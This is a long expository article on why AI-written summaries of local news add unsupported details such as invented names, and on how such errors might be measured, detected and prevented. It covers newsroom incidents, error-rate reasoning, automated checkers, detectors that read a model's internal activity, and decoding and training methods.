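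NewsBreak told Reuters that the shooting story came from another website, findplace.xyz, whose operators did not reply to the news agency. It said the charity stories relied on incorrect information on some of the charities' own web pages. It removed all the articles, but took four days to remove the one about the shooting. If NewsBreak is right, its software faithfully repeated other people's mistakes, and a person or someone else's model invented the shooting. Comparing the articles with the original pages would test this explanation, but no published account appears to do so. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1554* (2026) notes that nobody has identified which models were involved or how much they contributed.

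The NewsBreak case therefore provides little evidence about whether models fabricate more when a subject is obscure. It does show how an error can persist. Once a site has published a false story about a small town, a model that later summarizes the story can repeat the error while staying faithful to its source.

### Sports reports from a box score

In August 2023, the *Columbus Dispatch* and other Gannett newspapers published dozens of high school sports reports that a service called LedeAI had generated from basic match data. Data this thin is close to the extreme case for the fourth view, which predicts invented details such as a late winning goal or a delighted coach.

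Readers mocked some of the automated sports reports. Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) describes a football report that named no players and called the game a "close encounter of the athletic kind". KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*, which carries a CNN story, adds that many reports used identical phrases and repeated the date of the game several times. One soccer report gave the correct score but had a programmer's placeholder, in capital letters, where each team's mascot should have been.

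The placeholder suggests that the software was filling in a template. When a piece of data is missing, a template leaves a visible gap. A language model given the same score could have made up a name for the winners, such as the Eagles, and only people who knew the school would have noticed. The most widely ridiculed example of automated local news is therefore weak evidence for the fourth view, because template software can lack data without inventing anything.

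In WNYC Studios' *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*, LedeAI's defence was that its content is accurate as long as the data is. That may well be true of these reports, since they omitted names rather than giving false ones. Gannett paused the service in all its local markets and said it was "continually evaluating vendors". The *Dispatch* added a note to several stories saying it had corrected errors in "coding, programming or style".

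### Errors that did not come from summarizing

Lists of AI mistakes in journalism mix errors in summaries with very different cases. In July 2025, the *Wisconsin State Journal* published a front-page story about a development plan for downtown Madison that quoted a person who did not exist. Shreiner reports in *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?* that the newspaper blamed unauthorized use of AI, replaced the article with a newly reported one and fired the reporter. The reporter said she had received no training and no written policy on AI, although the newspaper's owner, Lee Enterprises, had installed the software on her work computer.

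The story was local and its source was invented, but there is no sign that the software was summarizing a document. A reporter who asks a model for help with a draft may be asking it to supply material, so the case belongs with closed-book questions, which a model answers without a source text. It doesn't show how often a model would add an invented person to a summary of the development plan itself.

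The early entries in Press Gazette's running list of incidents, introduced by Tobitt (2026) in *AI in journalism*, mostly concern fake authors and writers who used AI against their publication's rules. In one example, though, the *New York Times* published an AI summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, who led the opposition in the Canadian parliament, as a quotation from him. The summary may have been fair, and the error was presenting it as his own words. Poilievre's fame didn't prevent the mistake, though it probably helped someone notice it.

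### Why a list of incidents gives no error rate

An error rate needs a count of all the stories, including the correct ones. Published incidents provide only a count of errors that somebody noticed and reported. If *N* is the number of automated stories, *e* the share that contain an error, and *d* the chance that an error is noticed and reported, the expected number of incidents is

$$k = N \times e \times d$$

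Only *k* is known. The figures below are invented, but they show how misleading it could be.

| | Stories | Share with an error | Chance an error is reported | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National news | 10,000 | 2% | 20% | 40 |
| Local news | 10,000 | 4% | 1% | 4 |

Here the local stories have twice as many errors but a tenth as many reported incidents.

At two to six stories a day, Prism's site in Michigan would publish about 120 to 360 stories in two months, so three faulty stories would be roughly 0.8 to 2.5 percent of the total. If the station found only one in ten of the faulty stories, the true rate would be about 8 to 25 percent, and its report contains nothing that would narrow that range.

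Errors about little-known subjects are probably reported less often, because fewer people know enough to spot them. Millions of people know that Nadal isn't Brazilian. The Bridgeton story came to light because the police denied it, and the false food bank times because people arrived when there was no food. A wrong reason for a planning decision in Little Aldersby would do less visible harm. Local reporters are the people most likely to notice a false sentence about a council vote, but the *Statesman* has since lost 10 of its 18, according to Mills Rodrigo, and the McClatchy newspaper in Tacoma has lost the reporter who covered city hall and local schools.

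The bias can also run the other way. Interlochen Public Radio and Press Gazette looked for mistakes on sites they already distrusted, which may have made errors there more likely to be found for a while. The number of automated stories is also growing quickly, so incidents would become more common even if models made no more errors per story. Patch, which publishes local newsletters, told GBH that AI had helped it expand from 1,200 communities to over 7,000 within months (*Local Gannett owned websites are using AI to help write articles*, 2025). A company called Daily News, which launched in October 2026, had 45 local publications by early December, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* found that 11 of them had no local editor.

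The incidents are also a poor guide to which kind of error is most common. Any reader in Michigan can see that an article has put Traverse City in the wrong place, but only someone who followed the recall petition would notice that the article gave the wrong reason for it. Misplaced towns and leftover placeholders are therefore bound to be over-represented compared with plausible additions that nobody can easily check.

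### Rates from studies that counted everything

The audit of AI assistants by the BBC and the EBU, the association of public broadcasters, counted correct answers as well as faulty ones. Most of the subjects it asked about were probably well covered. It found that 20 percent of answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details, and 45 percent had a serious problem of some kind (EBU 2025). At least some problem appeared in 81 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *New research shows AI assistants often misrepresent news content*.

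Missing or misleading sources affected 31 percent of answers and accounted for a large part of the significant problems. Google's Gemini also raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three would average about 35 percent.

These rates can't represent well-known subjects in a comparison with local news, because the assistants had to find their own sources. But they do show that serious errors are common even when a subject is well covered, so a list of local mistakes, however long, isn't evidence that obscurity caused them. The figures are also getting old. The EBU and BBC noted some improvement since an earlier BBC study, and models have improved a great deal since then. No follow-up study appears to have been published, and the EBU was still citing the 2025 results the following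 summer, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

*AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (Johansen and Baumann, 2025) measured something closer to what Prism does. The researchers had three models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, rewrite some of a set of 104,761 Danish news articles from 2022 in the style of another outlet, then compared the names and numbers in each rewrite with those in its source.

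| | Missing from the rewrite | New in the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 24–38% | 12–27% |
| Numbers | 10–28% | 1–5% |

The models left out 24 to 30 percent of names when rewriting one article and 34 to 38 percent when combining two. The ranges cover different models, sets of articles and ways of rewriting.

The researchers compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with journalists by giving it the same 1,700 news agency articles that the journalists had adapted for their own outlets. The model left out 25.4 percent of the names, and the journalists left out 11.8 percent. The model left out 14.8 percent of the numbers, and the journalists 11.3 percent. In local news, leaving out a name can remove the only mention of that person readers would ever see.

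The new names matter more here. If a rewrite contained 20 names, 12 to 27 percent would mean that about two to five were not in the source. That rate is surprisingly high compared with the few additions HALoGEN found in summaries. The instructions probably explain part of the difference, since the standard prompt asked for a "verbose, restructured, and expansive" article of the same length as the original. To reach that length, a model has to replace whatever it omits, which makes added names more likely than in a summary. The prompt also named the outlet whose style the model should copy, and the model could have put that name in the article.

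Johansen and Baumann did not check whether the new names were correct, so the figures measure possible unsupported additions, not fabrications. Some may be harmless, such as the full name of a minister whom the source mentions only by title. They also didn't report results separately for famous and obscure subjects, though they have the sources and the rewrites and could sort the articles by how often their subjects had appeared in the Danish press. If the share of new names were the same for village councils as for the government in Copenhagen, checking a few hundred names from each group would show whether those in the village articles were more often false.

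## Whether errors about little-known people can be caught

The researchers who studied Danish news could list the names each rewrite added because they had the original article. To find out whether those names were correct, they would have needed other sources. A reader can check any summary against its source or against other evidence about its subject, but the second check is much harder when the subject is obscure.

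### Against the source and against the world

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, give a definition of each check. They wrote them for answers to questions, but they also fit summaries. Let $R$ be the reference text and $c$ any claim in the text under test, and read $\models$ as "supports":

$$\text{fails against the source if, for some } c,\; R \not\models c$$

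$$\text{fails against the world if, for some } c,\; R \models \neg c \;\text{ or } c \text{ is specific and false}$$

A single bad claim fails the whole text in either case. The checks disagree when a text adds something true that the reference lacks.

| Added first name | Check against the source | Check against the world |
|---|---|---|
| "Jean-Claude" Juncker | Fails | Passes |
| "Pat" Lally | Fails | Fails, because obituaries give the name as Mick |
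| "Margaret" Pettifer | Fails | Probably undecided, for lack of evidence |

Missing evidence is a problem even for subjects with a Wikipedia page. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write encyclopedia articles from memory, then used another model to compare the articles' claims with Wikipedia. For subjects that had a page, Wikipedia supported 68.4 percent of the claims, refuted 1.2 percent and left 30.5 percent undecided. GPT-5 mini was therefore right about 68 percent of the time if undecided claims count as errors, and about 98 percent if they are excluded. Wikipedia had no page for 43 percent of the subjects.

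Saeed and Razniewski count undecided claims separately, while Cao and colleagues count them as non-factual. Almost every detail added to a summary about a parish councillor would be undecided, so the measured error rate would depend largely on which method was used.

A model can also check claims from memory, but this works worst for obscure subjects. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn true sentences into false ones and then try to spot them. It caught 58 percent of the false sentences overall when it reasoned step by step, but less than 40 percent of those about people. It also caught more when the subjects had more Wikipedia page views. Newer models know more, but they probably still know nothing about Pettifer.

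In practice, most local summaries can therefore be checked only against their source. This check also rejects useful context, such as the background that human writers had added in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. It would reject the history that Tim Calabro adds to his stories in Vermont, so a newsroom should run the check on the model's draft before an editor adds anything.

### Checking claim by claim

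Suppose a model summarizes the Little Aldersby notice as "Councillor Margaret Pettifer proposed that the parish council object to turning the old chapel on Mill Lane into homes." An automatic check splits the sentence into separate claims, usually with a language model, then tests each claim against the notice.

| Claim | Does the notice support it? |
|---|---|
| Pettifer is a councillor | Yes |
| Pettifer's first name is Margaret | No |
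| Pettifer proposed that the parish council object | Yes |
| The application is to turn the old chapel into homes | Yes |
| The chapel is on Mill Lane | Yes |

The last step combines the results. FActScore, a widely used measure that Chiang and Lee (2024) examine in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, takes the share of claims that a body of evidence $C$ supports. If $A$ is the list of claims,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of claims in } A \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of claims in } A}$$

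Checked against the notice, the sentence scores 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. A story with 20 claims and the same invented name as its only error would score 95 percent, which looks good. Both texts would fail under the stricter rule from Valjakka and colleagues. An editor would find the list of failed claims more useful than either the score or the pass-or-fail result.

If the splitting step keeps "Margaret Pettifer proposed the objection" as one claim, the test may miss the error because most of the claim matches the notice. But splitting a text into more claims creates more chances for false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 64 percent of faultless stories with 20 claims.

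### Checkers outside familiar benchmarks

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human labels of whether a summary contained an error on 86 to 89 percent of summaries in two standard news collections. Only 18 percent of summaries in the larger collection contained an error, so a checker that passed every summary there would have agreed with the labels on 82 percent.

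Some of the disagreements probably came from mistakes in the labels. When both models disagreed with a label, two human reviewers sided with the models 71 percent of the time in one collection and 87 percent in the other. The reviewers had read the models' explanations, which may have influenced them.

Automatic measures that match human judgments on news often don't match them on other material. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared 14 automatic measures on seven datasets. One trained checker, SummaC-CV, had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human judgments on news summaries but almost none on summaries of patents. Even within news, Cheang and colleagues found that the automatic scores they tried on newer articles matched human judgments poorly.

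Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tested checkers on one-line hotel descriptions that a model had condensed from longer ones. They compared each checker's scores with the share of people who saw an error in each description.

| Method | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|
| Newer entailment model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Share of words that also appear in the source | 0.63 |
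| Older entailment model (DeBERTa) | 0.08 |

An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another. The newer entailment model barely beat simple word matching, which catches some errors much better than others. "Margaret" appears nowhere in the Little Aldersby notice, so a program that lists every name missing from the source would catch it with almost no computation. But word matching would miss the false sentence "The committee voted in favour of the conversion", because every word of it is in the notice.

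Language models did badly as judges when Schmidtová and colleagues asked them to mark the exact words that were wrong. GPT-4o marked 556 errors in texts where two groups of people had marked 320 and 315, and it often gave nonsensical reasons. o3-mini marked very few errors, but those were accurate. Asking the models to be more lenient led them to mark even more. These models are now old. Still, a newsroom that switched from GPT-4o to o3-mini would have measured a much lower error rate even if its summaries had not changed.

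Checkers often disagree. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examines AI answers based on Reddit comments. A specialized checker found no support for 28.8 percent of 2,000 claims, while a language model rejected only 11.0 percent of them. The two agreed in rejecting 8.7 percent. An editor with limited time could start with the claims that two checkers reject, but this would miss any error that only one catches.

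Checkers may also reject correct summaries of long transcripts. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found that five leading checkers were biased against summaries that reword heavily or draw on distant parts of the source. A correct sentence about a school-board vote may reword heavily and also combine a motion with a result that can come an hour later. Godbole and Jia advise users to test a checker by hand on their own kind of material.

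The closest test to local news used summaries of council meetings. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, where guessing scores 50 percent. A single Llama 3 judge scored 68 percent. The researchers then had four copies of the model debate each summary, two starting from the position that it was faithful and two that it wasn't. One debate raised the score to 75 percent, and combining three raised it to 78. The debates caught more errors but also produced more false alarms.

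Some of the remaining disagreement has no right answer. Experts judged 131 of 770 sentences from these summaries ambiguous, meaning the sentence was faithful on one reasonable reading and unfaithful on another.

### Judges that share the writer's knowledge

A judge model that has learned Juncker's first name might accept "Jean-Claude" in a summary even though the article never gives it. The best related evidence comes from grading answers to questions rather than summaries. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told models to grade answers against a supplied reference, then replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. A judge that followed the instructions would accept only answers that matched the wrong reference.

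On one set of questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.0 to 70.9 percent when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 99.7 to 99.3 percent, and its largest drop on any set was 2.8 points. The problem has therefore shrunk considerably in at least one family of models. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference helped but didn't solve the problem.

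The judges ignored the reference more often when the researchers replaced a name such as Gianluigi Buffon with a very famous one, such as Elizabeth II, than with an obscure one, such as Izumi Iimura. This suggests that a source check may work better for Pettifer than for a prime minister, because the judge has no prior information about Pettifer that could override the notice.

But the judges' accuracy fell most when they rejected answers that matched the replaced reference. Those rejections are false alarms, whereas accepting "Jean-Claude" would be a missed addition. A direct test would add first names to otherwise faithful summaries, using true names for famous people and plausible ones for unknown people, then compare how often a judge passes each kind.

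A model judging a summary can also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even those from different companies. When one model's answers were used to grade another's, wrong answers they shared counted as correct.

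Those graders had no document to consult, but a judge that has the Little Aldersby notice should be able to see that it never mentions parking. A shared misreading is harder to rule out, because the writer and the judge might both take "voted in favour" to mean that the committee approved the conversion.

### Correction by web search

Some systems try to fix errors as well as find them. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) tested two, CoVe and RARR, on 819 summaries of top Google News stories from 2023. Many of the summaries contained deliberate errors, such as "biologists" for "astronomers". Each system uses a language model to write questions about a summary, answers them from a body of evidence, and rewrites the summary to fit the answers.

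The table shows how strongly the corrected summaries still contradicted correct ones, according to an entailment model. Lower is better.

| Evidence for the answers | CoVe | RARR |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own memory | 42 | 40 |
| Short extracts from Bing results | 35 | 35 |
| Short extracts from Google results | 34 | 32 |
| The original article | 18 | 19 |

The original article was much better evidence than any search results, even for some of the year's most widely reported stories. On a separate factuality score, RARR did slightly better from memory than with any search engine, perhaps because it changed the summaries least without one. A newsroom already has the council paper it is summarizing, so a search is useful only for details the paper omits.

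Vladika and colleagues didn't test obscure subjects, but one of their examples suggests what could happen when a search finds nothing. The correct summary said that the founder of the media company Ozy Media had been arrested for fraud. CoVe's corrected version added the founder's name, Carlos Watson, and reported his arrest, then said there was no information about the arrest. The system had included a failed search in the summary as if it were a fact. For the notice, it could write that no information about Councillor Pettifer is available, which readers might take as a comment on the councillor.

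A better rule would use both checks. If the notice doesn't support "Margaret" and a search finds nothing, the program should delete the name. But it shouldn't remove a claim that the notice supports, such as Pettifer's proposal, just because a search fails.

Finding a namesake is more dangerous than finding nothing, because the namesake looks like confirmation. Suppose a summary invents the first name Margaret for a Councillor Pettifer, and a search finds a Councillor Margaret Pettifer in another county. A program that matches only the name and the office would approve the invented first name.

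Chiang and Lee showed that claim-by-claim checks can fail badly when people share a name. They gave models Wikipedia passages about people with the same name and asked for one biography. A Llama model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with an American football figure's death year. FActScore gave the paragraph 100 percent because Wikipedia supports each claim for one man or the other.

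The corrected version, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and checks every claim against that page alone. A biography that merged three men called John Hemming scored 100 percent on the old measure and 71 percent on the new one. The models tested were early ones, and ChatGPT already mixed people up much less than the open models did. The correction also relies on the right person having a Wikipedia page. Pettifer presumably has none, so the claims would be checked against someone else's page.

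Search results make errors about little-known people harder to catch because they favour the famous. According to *Bootstrapped Grouping of Results to Ambiguous Person Name Queries* (2013), Google's top ten results for "Michael Jordan" were all about the basketball player, and the second result about a well-known researcher of the same name ranked 47th. Search engines have changed since then, but a parish councillor is much less prominent than that researcher.

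*mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that collects the public work of experts. Before collecting anything, it runs one search, uses a model to check whether several notable people share the name, and stops for clarification if they do. This wouldn't protect Pettifer, because if only one notable person had the name, the tool would find no ambiguity and collect that person's work instead.

### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

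Models process familiar and unfamiliar names differently, as the experiments by Anthropic and by Ferrando and colleagues showed. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors to use such differences to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. In the simplest version, the detector reads the model's internal activity $h_i$ at token $i$ and computes

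$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. A name's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

The best version of the detector also adjusts the model slightly. For Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main alternative, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.71. With the threshold set to flag 10 percent of genuine details, the detector caught about 70 percent of invented ones.

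When invented names are rare, most of the detector's flags are wrong. If 20 of 1,000 names in a newsroom's summaries were invented, it would catch about 14 and wrongly flag 98 others, so one flag in eight would be right. Obeso and colleagues themselves consider the detector too unreliable for practical use.

The detector's training makes it a particularly poor fit for local news. Its training examples came from answers written without a source, and Claude labelled the details in them by searching the web. If Claude found too little information about a name, the researchers counted the name as invented. The detector could therefore flag "Pettifer", which the model copied correctly from the notice, as readily as "Margaret". The labelling process also made errors: in a test with planted mistakes, it caught 81 percent of them and wrongly rejected 16 percent of unchanged details.

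The detectors also don't target contradictions of a supplied document or false links between real things, such as a genuine quotation credited to the wrong councillor. Obeso and colleagues mention an earlier detector, by CH-Wang and colleagues (2024), that was trained on tasks such as summarization and looks for text inconsistent with the source. That design is better suited to checking a summary of a village notice.

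Newsrooms can't read the internal activity of a commercial chatbot, but they may be able to pass its summary through an open model and read that model's activity instead. Detectors built on one model worked almost as well on text from another.

### What people catch

People are not necessarily better checkers. Schmidtová and colleagues paid almost £800 for 124 crowd workers to mark errors in 496 hotel descriptions. Only 24 percent of the workers passed the attention checks, one of which described a hotel in Dubai as having a view of the Hudson River. Experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32 of them.

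The workers wrongly reported more errors when the source was longer. The researchers suspect that people marked a detail as wrong when they couldn't find it quickly, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. A 70-word notice avoids this problem because anyone can read it in under a minute and see that it doesn't include a first name.

A school-board transcript of 30,000 words takes about two hours to read at 250 words a minute. Searching it for a name like "Margaret" takes seconds, but finding the reason behind a vote is harder, because a speaker could have given it in any words. To be sure that nobody gave a reason, an editor would have to read the whole debate. Links to the relevant moment in the recording, like those in Civic Sunlight's newsletters, let an editor quickly confirm what someone said, but are less useful for confirming that something was never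 said.

Listening to the recording can also reveal misheard names, which pass every automatic check against the transcript. An editor who knew the councillor could notice the mistake without listening.

The newsroom accounts describe such catches but don't count them, so they don't show how much local knowledge adds to careful reading. A newsroom could measure this by planting errors in 50 summaries and giving them to a local editor and an outsider, both with the source documents. I expect the local editor would do much better on misheard names and wrong locations, but about as well as the outsider on additions like "unanimously", which anyone can catch by reading the notice.

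Local knowledge could make some of the details an AI adds harder to catch. An editor who has heard years of complaints about parking on Mill Lane may accept parking as the reason for the objection because it sounds right. Asking the editor to underline the words in the notice that support each claim would show that the notice doesn't give parking as the reason.

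## Which methods keep prior knowledge out of a summary

Researchers have also tried to prevent additions such as "Margaret" before an editor has to delete them, by changing how a model selects words, its training data or the user's instructions. Much of this work targets facts from training that override the source. A model has no such facts about Councillor Pettifer, so for local news the methods also need to stop it from filling gaps with likely details, such as a common first name or a typical reason for an objection.

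### Favouring words that the source makes likelier

A program can have a model predict each word twice, once with the source document and once without it. If a word is likely even without the source, the prediction comes from the model's training and the summary so far. The program can then make such words less likely and favour words that the source made more likely.

An early version, by van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, makes this change only when the model is unsure what to write next. With $c$ as the source, the score of a possible next token is

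$$\text{score}(y_t) = \begin{cases} \log p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t}) & \text{if } H < \tau \\ \log p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t}) - \lambda \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) & \text{if } H \geq \tau \end{cases}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words. The threshold $\tau$ sets the entropy at which the method intervenes, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The researchers had found that BART's entropy averaged 3.1 at the start of an unsupported passage and 2.4 at supported words.

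The effect on finished summaries was tiny. For BART, a factuality score designed for XSum rose from 0.126 to 0.128, while FactCC fell from 0.232 to 0.227. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the XSum score more because FactCC was trained only on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

Context-aware decoding, by Shi and colleagues, adjusts every word:

$$\text{weight} = p_{\text{with}} \times \left(\frac{p_{\text{with}}}{p_{\text{without}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

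Here $p_{\text{with}}$ and $p_{\text{without}}$ are a word's probabilities with and without the source. The word's new probability is proportional to its weight. The fraction is above 1 for words that the source makes more likely. For summaries, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Suppose a model has only three words to choose from at each of two points in a summary of the Little Aldersby notice. The probabilities without and with the notice are invented.

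| Summary so far | Next word | Without the notice | With the notice | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Councillor …" | Pettifer | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| | Margaret | 64% | 30% | 8% |
| | David | 32% | 10% | 2% |
| "The committee objected because of …" | parking | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| | noise | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| | cost | 50% | 20% | 10% |

For "Pettifer", the calculation is 0.60 × √(0.60/0.04) ≈ 2.32. The same calculation gives 0.21 for "Margaret" and 0.06 for "David". Dividing each figure by the total of 2.59 gives the last column.

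The method helps with the name because the notice contains a better word, but it makes the invented reason more likely. Although the notice never mentions parking, it mentions new dwellings, which the model associates with complaints about parking. The method can't distinguish a word that the source states from one that the source only suggests. It could also favour "Jean-Claude", because reading "Mr Juncker" makes that name more likely.

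In tests on news summaries, context-aware decoding raised all eight models' scores on FactKB, an automatic factuality checker. LLaMA 30B, which was not trained to follow instructions, rose from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum and from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. FLAN-T5 11B, which was trained to follow instructions, gained only 5.2 and 2.7 points, so current chatbots, which also have that training, may gain less too. The method also changed the obituary summary that had named "Pat Lally" and given a wrong age. The new version referred to "Actor Lally" and gave no age.

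### Newer versions of the method

Context-aware decoding can also reject a correct answer because the model already gave it a high probability without the source. In an example from *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B was given a passage listing the US hockey team's Olympic gold medals in 1960 and 1980. When asked for a year in which the team had won, it answered "1960" with ordinary decoding but "not provided" with context-aware decoding. The passage raised the probability of "1960" too little for the method to favour it.

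Several variants try to avoid this. AdaCAD makes a larger adjustment when the predictions with and without the source differ more, and CoCoA also adjusts for the model's confidence. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) adds a rule for choosing between predictions. If the source hardly changes the prediction and the model is confident without it, the method uses the prediction made without the source. Otherwise it nearly always uses the ordinary prediction made with the source, switching to CoCoA only when that prediction is uncertain.

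All four methods were tested on summaries of dialogues about a chosen topic. The scores come from AlignScore, a program that estimates how well a source supports a text.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | AdaCAD | CoCoA | No-worse decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8 | 77.4 | 75.8 | 75.1 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 68.9 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 61.5 | 71.0 |

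Context-aware decoding made Ministral less faithful, while the no-worse rule improved all three models by 2 to 4 points. But where a village notice has little influence on a word, the rule may let the model's habits determine that word, and those habits produce "Margaret".

Lee and colleagues split the adjustment into two parts. One compares the normal prompt with a prompt that tells the model to ignore the passage, and the other compares the normal prompt with one containing an unrelated passage. Across six models, their method raised scores by 7.2 points on passages that contradict well-known facts and by 0.8 points on ordinary passages. Context-aware decoding raised scores by 7.8 points on the contradicting passages but lowered them by 2.1 points on the ordinary ones.

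The new method helps more when a model has a memory to override, but it still helps when there isn't one, as with an unknown subject. On altered passages, it raised scores by 10.3 points on questions that a model could answer correctly from memory and by 6.7 points on the rest. When the passage lacked the answer and the instructions asked for the reply "unknown", models gave such a reply only 44.1 percent of the time with ordinary decoding and 50.0 percent with the new method.

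These methods need the probability of every possible next word, which commercial services may not provide. Tao and Agrawal could not run their method on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 for this reason. A newsroom would have to run an open-weight model, and writing a summary with the method by Lee and colleagues would take about three times as long.

### Training on text without names

A more drastic approach is to train a model that never learns facts about named people and places. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in their training text with labels such as "PERSON74", keeping each name's label the same throughout a document, but left dates and numbers unchanged. When someone uses the model, a program masks the names in the prompt in the same way and restores them in the answer.

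Masked training text would contain few first names, so a model trained on it would be unlikely to add "Margaret" to the label for Pettifer. The model could still mention parking, because the masking doesn't remove ordinary words about planning disputes.

The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text contained names. These are the scores, out of 100, for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters:

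| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | 34.1 | 2.9 |
| Questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD) | 55.9 | 59.8 |
| Checking claims against evidence (FEVER) | 86.9 | 94.7 |
| Detecting hallucinations (HaluBench) | 64.3 | 74.7 |

The knowledgeless model lost nearly all its factual recall but read supplied text better. In another test, models could search Wikipedia and had to either answer from what they found or decline. On one set of questions, the share of unsupported answers fell from 21.5 to 13.2 percent.

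This is the best evidence here that removing knowledge of particular subjects can make a model stick to a document. But the models were very small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the researchers had to fine-tune them separately for each test. None of the tests involved writing summaries. Developers also can't easily remove such knowledge from an existing model. When Cohen and colleagues continued training an ordinary model on masked text, its closed-book score fell only from 34.1 to 28.5.

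The name-finding program used for masking missed 10 to 13 percent of names, more often rare ones, so it might well miss "Pettifer". That may not matter much, because the knowledgeless model's FEVER score fell only from 93.8 to 89.6 when the researchers left all the names in. A bigger worry is that different forms of a name, such as "Barack Obama" and "President Obama", get different labels. If a transcript uses a councillor's full name in one place and "Cllr Pettifer" in another, the model could treat her as two people.

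### Masking names for an ordinary model

A newsroom could mask names without training a model. A program would change the notice to "Cllr PERSON1 proposed that the council object", send it to an ordinary chatbot and restore the name afterwards. The chatbot would still have its prior knowledge, but it would be less able to identify the person in the document.

Replacing names with placeholders should prevent errors like "Vice President Joe Biden" for a famous subject, unless other details in the article identify him. For an unknown subject, it removes the clues in the name. BART could not have inferred that the writer Jung Lee was South Korean from a name it hadn't seen. The chatbot could still write "Councillor Margaret PERSON1", which the program would turn into "Councillor Margaret Pettifer".

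Masking can also remove information that the model needs, as when researchers replaced "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses. A councillor's surname usually carries much less meaning, so a sensible compromise would be to mask people's names but keep those of places, organizations and laws.

The tests by Cohen and colleagues don't show how well this would work. They gave the knowledgeless model both masked and unmasked text, but they didn't give the ordinary model masked text. Testing the ordinary model on masked text would show how much of the benefit comes from the masked prompt and how much from the training.

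### Training against marked errors

Fine-tuning can target a model's tendency to add details, whoever the subject is. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* describes three ways to train models to imitate faithful summaries and avoid words marked as inconsistent with the source. GPT-4o marked these words in about 112,000 summaries written by four small models.

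Gradient ascent reverses the usual training signal for the marked words. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty that depends on the probability $p$ of each marked word:

$$\text{penalty} = -\varepsilon \log(1 - p)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the weight given to bad examples. If the model gives "Margaret" a probability of 30 percent, the penalty is $0.36\varepsilon$, and at 1 percent it is $0.01\varepsilon$. Task vector negation trains a separate copy of the model on the unfaithful summaries, then subtracts the resulting parameter changes from the original model.

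The baseline in this table is the same model trained only on the faithful summaries. GPT-4o scored each summary out of 5 for consistency with its source.

| Articles or chats | Baseline | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood training | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 4.73 | 4.74 | 4.80 | 4.79 |
| SAMSum | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |
| XSum | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.69 |

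Unlikelihood training was the most stable of the three. Gradient ascent helped only when $\varepsilon$ was very small, and larger values could leave the model unable to write coherent text. Judging from the formulas, this may be because the unlikelihood penalty shrinks to almost nothing once a word is improbable, while gradient ascent keeps pushing the probability down without limit.

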